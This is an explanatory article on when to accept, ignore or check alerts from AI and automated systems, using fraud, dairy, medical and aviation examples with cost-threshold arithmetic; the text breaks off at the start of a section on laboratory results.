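# How the cost of checking an AI alert changes the best response to it, and when the check is skipped

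## What has to be known before deciding how to treat an alert

An alert is a message from an automated system that something needs attention. Banks use AI systems that flag suspicious card payments, and security teams use others that flag possible break-ins to a computer network. Simpler alarms have done the same job for decades in cockpits and factories. The person who receives an alert often can't tell whether it is true just by looking at it. They can accept it (act on it without checking), ignore it (do nothing, also without checking), or check it (gather more evidence on whether it is true before deciding whether to act). Some of the literature calls checking "verification". A check guards against acting on a false alert or ignoring a true one, though the check itself may be wrong. It also takes time, money or attention, and when it takes too much, accepting or ignoring the alert is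 better, even though that will sometimes be a mistake.

Suppose a bank's AI system flags card payments as fraud. The bank loses 900 if it ignores an alert and the payment was fraudulent, and 100 if it blocks a genuine payment (both figures are invented). It can also have an analyst check the payment first, at a cost that depends on how the bank organises the work. Seven quantities describe the bank's position.

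| Quantity | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases in which the problem is really present | 1% of payments |
| Hit rate | Share of real problems that trigger an alert | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases that trigger an alert | 5% |
| Predictive value (p) | Probability that an alert is true, given that the system raised it | about 0.154 |
| Miss cost (M) | Loss from ignoring a true alert, compared with acting on it | 900 |
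| False-action cost (F) | Loss from acting on a false alert, compared with ignoring it | 100 |
| Checking cost (c) | Everything one check uses up | varies |

This way of setting out the problem has precedents in medicine and engineering. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two threshold probabilities of disease. In their model, a doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test first only in between. The checking range, meaning the predictive values for which a check is the lowest-cost response, applies the same idea to alerts. A teaching note by Kohn (2009), *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, sets out the theory using the costs of failing to treat a sick patient, treating a healthy one and testing, which correspond to M, F and c. Djulbegovic,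 Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, rank the model among the most significant advances in medical decision-making, but object that it leaves out the decision-maker's own values and often fails where doctors define a disease by its outcomes. The engineering precedent is signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed in the early 1950s to treat a detector's ability to tell signal from noise separately from the choice of its cut-off. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied it to flight decks, automated factories and power-plant control rooms, and modelled the alarm and the person who answers it as a single detection system.

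### How likely it is that an alert is true

It is tempting to read the hit rate as the chance that an alert is true. Counting shows why that is wrong. Out of 100,000 payments at a base rate of 1%, 1,000 are fraudulent, and the system flags 900 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 genuine payments, which makes 4,950. The bank's staff face 5,850 alerts, of which 900 are true, so p is 900/5,850, or about 0.154. Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in general form:

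p = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

More than five in six alerts are therefore false, even though the alarm catches nine frauds in ten. If fraud becomes rarer and the alarm stays the same, p falls. At a base rate of 0.3%, the system flags 270 frauds and 4,985 genuine payments, so p is about 0.051. The number of false alerts hardly changes, because nearly all the payments were already genuine.

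*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) expresses this as a comparison between the number of real targets times the hit rate and the size of the population times the false-alarm rate. When the second figure is far larger, the paper calls the flags epistemically meaningless. That slightly overstates the problem, because the bank's alarm multiplies the odds of fraud by 18 (90% divided by 5%) at any base rate. But if fraud is very rare, the odds are still low after that increase.

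Real base rates can be much lower than 1%. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives half-yearly figures from 2022 to 2024 in which fraud made up 0.014% to 0.016% of card payments by number. At a base rate of 0.015%, the alarm in the example would have a p of about 0.0027, or one true alert in 370. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.07% to bring p back to 0.154. The share of true alerts can be even lower in network security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, reports that at one large site only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

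Published predictive values need care for the same reason. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) reports a predictive value of 0.1166 at a hit rate of about 89% for the fraud system then in use at the Spanish bank BBVA, similar to the invented bank's figures. But the test payments all came from cards with at least one fraud. About 2.3% of the payments on those cards were fraudulent, compared with roughly 0.014% in the bank's full records. The same system would almost certainly have had a far lower predictive value on ordinary payments.

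An organisation can also estimate p directly from the share of past alerts that turned out to be true, if it knows how those alerts turned out. The hit rate is harder to estimate because it requires a count of the problems that triggered no alert. Banks learn of those from customers' fraud reports, but Wedge's team could match only 111,897 of 122,913 reports of fraudulent card use to a payment.

Many AI systems give each case a score and raise an alert when the score passes a set level, the alarm threshold. A likelihood alarm instead has several levels that show how probable the problem is. Either way, a score of 0.8 is a predictive value of 0.8 only if about 80% of the cases with that score are real. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) makes this an explicit condition of its method, because a score that only ranks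 payments from most to least suspicious can't be used to weigh costs.

### What the two mistakes cost

M and F are each a difference between the costs of two outcomes, and it is easy to enter the wrong number. In the cost table that Höppner and colleagues use, a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, while acting on an alert costs a fixed administrative sum whether the alert was true or false. In their example, the payment is €1,000 and the administrative cost is €10. Ignoring a true alert costs €1,000 and acting on it costs €10, so M is €990. Acting on a false alert costs €10 and ignoring it costs nothing, so F is €10. The break-even probability, at which acting and ignoring have the same expected cost, is F/(F+M), or 0.01 here. Höppner and colleagues derive the same threshold another way. A bank with those costs should act on an alert even if the payment is 90% likely to be genuine,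 because the 10% chance of fraud is above the 1% threshold.

For the invented bank, the break-even probability is 100/(100+900), or 0.1. Of the two predictive values calculated earlier, 0.154 is above it and 0.051 is below it.

M is usually easier to estimate than F, because a stolen sum leaves a record. Estimates of F tend to be too low. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of wrongly blocked sales go through on a second try, and counted only the 1.75% fee the bank would have earned on the rest. On those assumptions, wrongly blocking a €100 payment costs the bank 88 cents. Across the BBVA system's errors, the average cost was about €1.10 for a false alert and €26 for a missed fraud. But Wedge and colleagues also cite a survey in which 32% of shoppers stopped buying from a merchant after a declined payment and another 26% bought less. The merchant bears those losses, but the researchers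 expect banks to lose customers this way too, and they don't estimate that cost. If F is too low, the break-even probability is also too low, and blocking looks better than it is.

### What a check uses up

Staff time is the part of a check's cost that organisations find easiest to count. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) model the finances of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. They estimate staff cost by multiplying the number of alerts by the share that need a person, the hours each task takes and the hourly cost of whoever does it. In a user study reported in *SherAgent* (2026), analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. If a fraud check took 15 minutes, checking all 5,850 of the invented bank's alerts would take more than 1,460 hours. At an hourly cost of 60, each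 check would cost 15 in wages. Measured hours can overstate the work, however, because a common metric, the mean time to analyse, counts all the time between the start and end of an analysis, including any that the analyst spent waiting or on something else.

The delay caused by checking is a separate cost. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies an alert at an Israeli cheese factory that indicates a milk tank is empty. The operator responds by pressing a button that flushes the tank with detergent. Occasionally a shorted sensor triggers a false alert and the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. To check, the operator has to walk to the tank, climb a ladder and look under the lid, which takes about 15 minutes. If the tank was empty, that delay costs 750 shekels in lost production.

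Each tank runs empty 4.8 times a day, while only about one sensor among the thirty tanks fails each month, so the high base rate puts p above 0.999. The expected loss is little more than one shekel for accepting the alert and nearly 750 for checking it. Even if an operator who is right nine times in ten believes the tank is full, the expected loss from pressing the button is only about 11 shekels.

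In other settings, the harm from delay grows less evenly. Casoria and colleagues cite a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that intruders in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to "break out", or spread from the first machine they entered to others. If an alert waits half an hour in a queue, a 20-minute check may finish after the damage has begun. The cost of checking then includes part of M.

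Checking an alert also takes the person away from other work. The dairy's operator is out of the control room for those 15 minutes, which matters most in the morning, when the milk tankers arrive. Douer and colleagues mention this neglected work and the effort of the climb, but give no figure for either. One way to estimate neglected work is to measure performance on the other task with and without the alerts. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, did this with student pilots, who had to hold a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while an imperfect alarm warned them of other aircraft. Performance on the flying task improved with the alarm that gave more false alerts, although the researchers had expected more interruptions. Perhaps the pilots trusted that alarm more when it was silent, and so looked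 away from their main task less. The effect on other work therefore needs to be measured rather than assumed. Adding the value of neglected work to wages can also count the same time twice. If a bank can hire more analysts whenever it needs them, their wages already cover the lost time. If the number of analysts is fixed, the better measure is the value of whatever they would otherwise have done.

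The loss of attention from repeated checking is the hardest part of the burden to estimate. Late in a long run of false alerts, an analyst may check less carefully, and each further check may make the next one worse. Ndichu and colleagues define a measure of this decline, the fall in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and a given hour, and another for the share of alerts on which nobody ever reaches a decision. An organisation could estimate the first by giving analysts cases with known answers at different hours. However, the survey's evidence for this decline is mostly qualitative and comes from what analysts say about their own work.

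Most calculations leave out much of the cost of checking an alert. Wedge and colleagues omit analysts' time. Höppner and colleagues combine the investigation and the call to the cardholder into one fixed charge for every alert, so accepting an alert can't be compared with checking it. None of the fraud and dairy studies quantifies wear. A figure for c that includes only wages is therefore likely to be too low, and someone who skips a check with a low calculated cost may be responding to costs the calculation omits.

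### When the alarm is silent

An alarm is silent most of the time, and its silence is also information. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions: compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, which is staying passive while it is silent. He built on the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). At the invented bank, reliance means letting 94,150 unflagged payments through unchecked, of which 100, or about one in 940, are fraudulent. At the lower base rate of 0.3%, the figure is about one in 3,160. When fraud is rarer, staff therefore have less reason to comply and more reason to rely. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes this pattern for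 alarm systems in general.

In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. It is less settled how separate the two are in practice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) calls them "somewhat independent", and Manzey and colleagues cite experiments on both sides, including some in which false alarms also reduced reliance. The distinction matters for the arithmetic either way, because accepting, ignoring and checking an alert are all responses to an alarm that has sounded, and none of them catches the 100 frauds that the system never flagged, which cost the bank 900 each.

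## Choosing between accepting, ignoring and checking a single alert

The person who receives an alert can estimate the average cost of accepting, ignoring or checking it and choose the response with the lowest. The calculation needs only p, M, F and c if a check is quick and always right, and a few more terms if it is slow or sometimes wrong.

### A check that is always right

If the bank ignores an alert, it loses M when the alert is true, which happens with probability p, so the expected cost is pM. If it accepts the alert, it loses F when the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it checks, it pays c and then does the right thing. M and F measure only the extra loss from doing the wrong thing, so the total cost of checking is c.

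Checking is therefore the cheapest response when c is smaller than both pM and (1 − p)F. Rearranging those two conditions gives the checking range:

c/M < p < 1 − c/F

The bank should ignore the alert below this range and accept it above. For the alarm with a p of 0.154 and a check that costs 9, ignoring an alert costs about 138 on average, accepting it costs 85 and checking it costs 9. Across the 5,850 alerts from 100,000 payments, accepting every alert would cost 495,000 in wrongly blocked payments, while checking every alert would cost about 53,000.

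As c rises, the two limits move towards each other. They meet when c/M = 1 − c/F, which gives

c = FM/(F + M)

For the bank, this closing cost is 90. At the break-even probability of 0.1, ignoring an alert costs 0.1 × 900 = 90 and accepting it costs 0.9 × 100 = 90. At any other probability, one of the two costs less than 90, so the bank gains most from a check at 0.1. A check that costs more than 90 isn't worth buying for any alert.

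| Cost of a check (c) | Ignore if p is below | Accept if p is above | Width of the checking range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 45 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 81 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

These limits are the simplest form of the two probabilities that Pauker and Kassirer derived for doctors. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* calls the lower one the "testing" threshold and the upper one the "test-treatment" threshold.

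The same rule applies to checking an AI's answer instead of an alarm. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose answers each get a cheap automatic score. The user can accept an answer, reject it, or use costlier "strong" verification, such as having a person inspect it. If the scores are calibrated, meaning they can be read as probabilities, the best policy has two thresholds and uses strong verification for scores between them. The cost of that policy is the smallest of three terms for each answer, averaged over all answers. The terms correspond to c, (1 − p)F and pM.

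Kiyani and colleagues also point out that a score that always equals the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't separate good answers from bad ones. They use "sharpness" to mean how often scores fall near 0 or 1. The bank would also benefit from a sharper alarm. Suppose a check costs 45 and every alert has a p of 0.154, so the bank checks them all. A sharper alarm might split those alerts into a quarter with a p of 0.6 and three-quarters with a p of about 0.005. The bank could then accept the first group and ignore the second without checking any, and the average cost per alert would fall from 45 to about 13.

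### What happens as checks become dearer

Each extra unit of c raises the lower limit by 1/M and reduces the upper limit by 1/F. Since M is nine times F at the bank, the upper limit moves nine times as fast, and nearly all the width that the range loses in the table comes from its upper end. When the problem is rare, though, most of the alerts that lose their check may be ignored rather than accepted, because most alerts have a low p and are affected by the rise in the lower limit.

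**When checking costs too much, people should accept alerts above the break-even probability and ignore those below it.** For the bank's alarm, p is 0.154 at a base rate of 1%, and the best alternative to checking is to accept the alert, at a cost of 85. The bank should therefore check until c reaches about 85 and then block every flagged payment. At a base rate of 0.3%, p is 0.051, and the best alternative is to ignore the alert, at a cost of 46. In that case, the bank should stop checking when c reaches about 46 and let every flagged payment through.

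A manager couldn't tell the two cases apart by the number of checks alone, because it falls by the same amount in both. In the first case, the bank would block 4,950 genuine payments out of every 100,000, while in the second it would let through 270 frauds that its system had flagged. At any checking cost between 46 and 85, the bank should check every alert at the higher base rate and none at the lower one.

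At a base rate of 0.015%, roughly that of European card payments, p is about 0.0027 and ignoring an alert costs only about 2.40. An analyst paid 60 an hour would have to finish a check in less than two and a half minutes for it to be worth the cost.

Malaria testing is a real case in which the checking range closes. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) compared testing, treating without a test, and doing neither for patients with fever in rural Burkina Faso. They call the cost at which the range closes the "maximal test cost". The rapid test cost €0.71. For patients aged five and over in the rainy season, the maximal test cost was €0.64, so testing wasn't worthwhile. Their chance of having malaria was 25.1%, below the standard drug's break-even probability of 52.5%, so the best response was to give them neither the test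 nor the drug. For children under five in the same season, the maximal test cost was €0.44, but their chance of malaria was 63.1% and their break-even probability was 1.1%, so the best response was to treat them all without a test.

The price of the drug mattered as much as the price of the test. An older drug combination cost €0.14 for an adult instead of €2, which lowered the older group's break-even probability to 10.3%. The same patients, with the same 25.1% chance of malaria, should then get the cheaper drug without a test. These results all depend on valuing an averted death at €3,150. At €525, the lowest value that Bisoffi and colleagues considered, the standard drug wasn't worth its price for the older group even when the diagnosis was certain.

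### A check that can be wrong

Real checks make mistakes. Let s, the sensitivity, be the share of true alerts that a check confirms, and t, the specificity, the share of false alerts that it clears. If the bank follows the result of the check, it still loses M on the true alerts that the check clears and F on the false ones that it confirms. The expected cost of checking is now

c + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − t)F

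Comparing this with pM gives the lower limit of the checking range, and comparing it with (1 − p)F gives the upper one:

lower limit = (c + (1 − t)F) / (sM + (1 − t)F)

upper limit = (tF − c) / (tF + (1 − s)M)

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the same two formulas in medical notation and shows that the net benefit of a test is greatest at the break-even probability. The range therefore closes when c reaches (s + t − 1)FM/(F + M).

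Suppose the bank's check costs 9 and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. Checking is then the best response when p is between 14/815, or about 0.017, and 86/185, or about 0.465. The range for a perfect check at the same price was 0.01 to 0.91, so the check's errors remove about half of it, again mostly from the top. The closing cost falls from 90 to 76.5. The most worth paying for a check falls from 85 to about 67 for the alarm with a p of 0.154, and from 46 to about 37 for the one with a p of 0.051.

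The values of s and t have to come from flagged payments, because a check may be less accurate on those than on payments in general. The genuine payments that a fraud alarm flags are the ones that look most like fraud, and an analyst who sees the same data may find them suspicious too. Böttcher and Felder note that manufacturers usually report how well each medical test performs alone, not whether different tests tend to make the same mistakes.

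### Why a check has to be able to change the action

With those error rates, the upper limit is only about 0.51 even if the check is free. An alert with a p of 0.6 is still quite uncertain, but checking it wouldn't change what the bank does. If the check confirms the alert, p rises to 0.96 and the bank blocks the payment. If the check clears it, p falls to 0.14, which is still above the break-even probability of 0.1, so the bank should block the payment anyway.

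*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* illustrates the same point with two patients in Uganda who may have tuberculosis. One has a moderate probability of disease, and a negative test result brings it below the level at which a doctor should treat. The other's probability is so high that it stays above that level even after a negative result, so the test is unnecessary. A check is also wasted if people disregard its result. Bisoffi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which health workers still treated patients for malaria after a negative test.

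A check is worth making if it costs no more than its value of information, which is the expected cost of the best response without the check minus the expected cost of deciding after seeing the result. Böttcher and Felder trace this calculation to 1884, when Charles Peirce worked out the average profit from predicting tornadoes. Peirce considered only cases where people would do nothing without a forecast, which gives the lower limit of the range but not the upper one.

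A check's score has to allow for the agent choosing a different action after it sees the result, and it is easy to design a system that leaves this out. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that act on stored information which may be out of date. It proves that a check does not, on average, reduce the expected loss from the action the agent already plans to take. For example, blocking the payment in the bank's alert with a p of 0.6 has an expected loss of 40. With probability 0.56 the check confirms the alert and that loss falls to about 3.6, and with probability 0.44 the check clears it and the loss rises to about 86. The average is still 40. An agent that scored checks only by how much they reduced this loss would therefore never make a check that had a cost.

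Wang and colleagues also show how the best response changes as the stakes rise. In their example, an agent stored a customer's address sixty days ago. It can send printed documents to that address without checking it, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. If the stakes are high enough and the check is imperfect, the agent should skip the check and decline to ship, because even a reassuring result would leave too much risk.

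The bank's alerts follow the same pattern. Suppose p stays at 0.051, F at 100 and the cost of the imperfect check at 9, while M grows with the size of the payment. The bank should ignore the alert if M is below about 300, check it if M is between 300 and roughly 15,800, and block the payment without a check if M is above that. With a perfect check, the bank would keep checking however large the payment. In practice F probably grows with the payment too, since customers are likely to mind more when a bank blocks a large purchase. In that case, the bank should keep checking when M is well above 15,800.

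Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into a system that decides which facts an agent should check before it acts. On ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tasks in which agents use software tools, the system spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither approved a harmful action at the point of decision. A broader measure of harm was 7.03% for the new system and 6.82% for the fixed policy. In a second environment, where the researchers used only the core of the method, the saving was 21.3%, and the agents completed slightly fewer tasks.

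### A check that takes time

Suppose a real problem does r of harm per minute until someone acts, and a check takes τ minutes. The harm builds up only if the alert is true, so a slow but otherwise perfect check costs

c + prτ

If the alarm with a p of 0.154 and a c of 9 concerns a stolen card, the thief may keep spending during the check, doing harm of 30 per minute. A 5-minute check then costs 9 plus an expected harm of 23, or 32 in total, which is less than the 85 it costs to accept the alert. If the check takes 20 minutes, it costs 9 + 92 = 101, so the bank should block the card at once. Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 16 minutes.

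For the alarm with a p of 0.051, however, the 20-minute check is still worthwhile, because it costs 9 + 31 = 40, while ignoring the alert costs 46. A slow check can therefore be worthwhile for a doubtful alert but not for a more credible one. The more credible alert is more likely to be true, so waiting does more harm, which the bank can avoid by accepting the alert immediately. If the bank doesn't check the doubtful alert, it will ignore it and prevent none of the harm.

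The limits of the range become c/(M − rτ) and (F − c)/(F + rτ), as long as some of the loss can still be prevented when the check ends. When r is 30 per minute, the range is 0.012 to 0.364 for a 5-minute check and 0.03 to 0.13 for a 20-minute check.

*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes urgent situations, where the cost grows throughout the delay, from those with a deadline, where delay costs little or nothing until a certain point and then a great deal. If the bank can recall a transfer for up to an hour, a 50-minute check costs only c, but a 70-minute check costs c + pM, which is always worse than ignoring the alert.

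Delay also changes what the bank should do if it never checks the alert. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) shows that the probability needed to justify an action rises as the action becomes less useful. After 20 minutes of spending at 30 per minute, blocking the card can save only 300 of the original 900, and the break-even probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.25. An alert with a p of 0.154 was worth accepting when it arrived, but not after 20 minutes in a queue without a check. If the bank can hold the payment while an analyst checks it, a thief gains nothing from the wait. The delay then affects honest customers instead, adding a cost of (1 − p) times whatever the wait costs them.

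Collision warnings in aircraft leave almost no time for a check. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) distinguishes a traffic alert, which warns of a nearby aircraft, from a resolution advisory, which recommends a specific manoeuvre when a collision may be coming. According to the US aviation regulator's *ACAS Safety Letter* (FAA, 2022), a resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. A pilot should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, according to NASA (2023). The UK regulator's rule *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* (CAA) requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. After an accident investigation, the UN's aviation agency urged governments to stress the same point in its letter *ACAS Provisions and Operational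 Procedures* (ICAO, 2002).

The crew can still do some checking earlier. The traffic alert comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point, and the FAA letter says that it helps the crew look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible advisory. Checking then takes no time away from the manoeuvre. Crews don't always comply with the advisory, though. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, cites European radar data in which crews followed only 38% of advisories correctly.

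### When one check can lead to another

After an inconclusive check, a person can often make another. Statisticians call this an optimal stopping problem: at each stage, the person decides whether to act on what they know or pay to learn more. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, write the rule as a recursion. With p now standing for the current probability, the lowest achievable cost at stage t is

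V(t) = the smaller of [the lower of pM and (1 − p)F] and [c(t) + the expected value of V(t + 1)]

The first bracket is the cost of acting now. The second bracket is the cost of the next check plus the expected cost of making the best decisions after it. The calculation starts from the last possible check and works backwards.

A later check can improve a prediction without being worth its cost. Foo and Chang applied the rule to records of 303 patients with suspected heart disease, who had a basic examination, then an exercise test, then imaging. Imaging raised a standard measure of predictive accuracy, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.861 to 0.898. But it reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by only 0.008, from 0.424 to 0.416, and added 0.04 to the cost of testing, so the best policy was to stop after the exercise test. In a set of 569 breast tissue samples, a full review reduced the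 average loss by 0.068, from 0.154 to 0.086, and added 0.03 to the cost. The researchers chose the testing costs for illustration and compared whole stages of testing across all patients, so the results don't show when to stop for any one patient.

Looking only one check ahead can also make a person stop too soon. A single imperfect check was worthless for the bank's alert with a p of 0.6, because the bank would block the payment whatever the result. But suppose the bank can make a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks' errors are independent. If both clear the payment, p falls to about 0.016, and the bank should let the payment through. The bank needs the second check only when the first clears the payment, which happens 44% of the time, so at 9 per check, checking costs about 13 on average. Adding the expected cost of the remaining mistakes brings the total to about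 22, compared with 40 for blocking immediately. The upper limit of 0.465 therefore applies only when the bank can make a single check. Wang and colleagues deal with this by having their system look two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile.

If both checks make the same mistakes, the second adds no information, and the bank should go back to blocking the payment. A second analyst who reads the same screen is likely to be less useful than a call to the customer.

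Böttcher and Felder show that when tests err independently, their order changes the expected cost of testing but not how much the full sequence reveals. It makes sense to start with a test that is cheap or that often makes a second one unnecessary. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applies similar reasoning to statistical tests that can use both cheap AI judgements and expensive human ones. The experimenter can send an item to the AI, to a person, or to the AI and then a person, and can stop once there is enough evidence.

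### An alert too reliable to check

At the other extreme, an alert can be so reliable that no practical check is worth making, as with the empty-tank alert at the Israeli cheese factory. Accepting that alert has an expected loss of little more than one shekel. A delay in cleaning an empty tank costs 50 shekels a minute, so even a two-second check would cost more than it saved.

The operator's own doubts don't change this. The 15-minute inspection would be worthwhile only if the probability that the tank is empty fell below about 87%. That would take evidence that cut the odds of an empty tank by a factor of nearly 600. The operator's memory, which Douer and colleagues assume is right nine times in ten, cuts them by a factor of only 9.

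To quantify how much the operator contributes in a case like this, the researchers used a measure from *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018). The measure is the uncertainty that remains about a person's action once the system's output is known, divided by the uncertainty beforehand. It is 1 if the person acts independently of the system and 0 if the system's output completely determines what the person does. An operator who follows the best policy at the dairy flushes the tank whenever the alert sounds and never otherwise, so the measure is 0, and the factory could get the same results by connecting the alarm directly to the cleaning system.

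Douer and colleagues described an incident to five people at the dairy in which an operator accepts a false alert during a busy shift and ruins 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought that the person in the story had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held that person fully responsible, and a production worker took a similar view. In another story, the operator checks, finds the tank empty and loses 750 shekels through the delay. Most of the five approved of the check, although the model counts it as a mistake. Five opinions are only anecdotal evidence, as the researchers say, but an operator who expects this kind of blame has a personal reason to make checks that cost the factory money.

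The managers may also have had a point about the first story. The supervisor had filled that tank half an hour before the alert, and a full tank lasts about four hours. A reliable record of the filling time could well be enough to justify a check. The operator in the story didn't have that information, and the model's figure of nine times in ten is an average that doesn't distinguish a vague memory from a definite record. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model leaves out time and assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of how the person and the system perform. A measured contribution of zero therefore describes typical alerts, and the operator could still be useful when something is clearly wrong.

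### How much depends on the assumptions

The rule treats p as known, but it is usually an estimate. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) examines a model that estimates whether patients in intensive care have pneumonia. For one patient the probability was 0.134, just above the testing threshold of 0.12, so the recommendation was to gather more information. One input, the probability that a patient with pneumonia has a raised white blood cell count, was set at 0.7. If the true value were below 0.676, the recommendation would change to withholding treatment without further tests.

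At the bank, the risk of a wrong recommendation depends on the cost of a check. When a perfect check costs 9, checking is the best response at any base rate between 0.056% and 36%, so a rough estimate of the base rate is enough. When it costs 81, checking is best only between 0.55% and 1.29%. But less is at stake when checks are expensive, because a check is worth at most 90 before subtracting its cost, so one that costs 81 saves at most 9 per alert. Near either limit, the two competing responses cost almost the same, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

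A larger problem is that an organisation that stops checking may also stop learning what p is. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by using strong verification on a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject. It adjusts its thresholds only when strong verification returns a result.

The rule also requires M, F and c to be in the same units, and people often disagree about how to compare them. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when doctors should treat a patient for suspected tuberculosis. Calculations based on expected harm put the break-even probability at about 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. A threshold of 2% to 3% implies that missing a case is 32 to 49 times as bad as treating a healthy person, while one of 20% to 50% implies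 that it is one to four times as bad.

Doctors may be misjudging the risks, or they may care more about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. De Rooij and colleagues discuss both explanations. In one of the studies, from Rwanda, including costs and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, which closes only part of the gap. The calculation can correct a mistake about the risks, but if the difference comes from the doctors' values, those values belong in M and F. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this with a factor that weights the harm of treatment more or less than the harm of the disease.

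Giving more weight to wrongly blocked customers can reverse what the bank should do when checks become too expensive. If the bank decided that wrongly blocking a customer was three times as bad as it had assumed, F would be 300 and the break-even probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.25. An alert with a p of 0.154 would then be below the break-even probability, so without a check the bank should let the payment through instead of blocking it.

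Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice, which can happen when the harm is part of the definition of the disease. A security team would make this mistake if it called an alert true only when an intrusion had caused damage, so that p already included the chance of damage, and then reduced M to allow for intrusions that cause none.

Finally, the rule assumes that people care only about average costs. That is reasonable for a large bank, where thousands of small losses average out, but less so for a small firm that one missed intrusion could ruin. If acting in time prevents the whole loss, a perfect check replaces an uncertain loss with a fixed cost, and a cautious person might pay more for it than the rule allows. For example, when p is 0.051, they might pay 60 to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of losing 900, even though ignoring the alert costs only 46 on average.

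Caution doesn't always favour checking, though. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, analyse doctors who dislike not knowing which of two estimates of a disease's probability is right. These doctors start testing at a lower probability of disease, but they also start treating without a test at a lower probability. They do so because a patient who gets the right treatment is usually still worse off than someone who was never ill, and treatment narrows that gap. Whether the doctors test more or less overall depends on which of the two thresholds falls further, which can't be determined from the model. If doctors are instead uncertain whether the treatment will work, the same dislike of uncertainty makes them less willing to treat.

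## Predicting whether people will check: the laboratory evidence

The rule for choosing between accepting, ignoring and checking an alert gives the response with the lowest average cost. People at work could easily respond differently, because they have only a few seconds to choose, have other tasks waiting, and may dread one mistake more than the other. Manzey and colleagues tested how people respond in four experiments with 256 students. In one experiment, nobody could check an alert. In another, a check took about 8 seconds, and in a third, about 14 seconds. In the remaining experiment, participants also had an extra task.

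### The task and its pay-offs

Each participant ran the simulated control room of a chemical plant. Containers of finished product passed a control station, where an automatic system showed a green light if it classified the contents as sound and a red light, the alert, if it classified them as faulty. The participant had five seconds to decide whether to send the container for rework or let it pass. They also had to keep ordering chemicals for the plant by calculating the difference between two numbers, typing it in and clicking a button.

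The system always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Only the base rate of faulty containers differed between the five groups, from 5% to 81%, so the alerts had predictive values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then estimated how often the system had been right. The researchers showed them the true figures afterwards, so not knowing p can't explain much of what they did next.

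A correct decision about a container earned 2 points, and a wrong one lost 2. Each correct order earned 1.5 points, and part of the participants' pay depended on their total. A wrong decision therefore left a participant 4 points worse off than a right one, whether it let a faulty container through or sent a sound one for rework. In the rule, this makes M and F both 4 and the break-even probability 0.5.

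### When nobody could check

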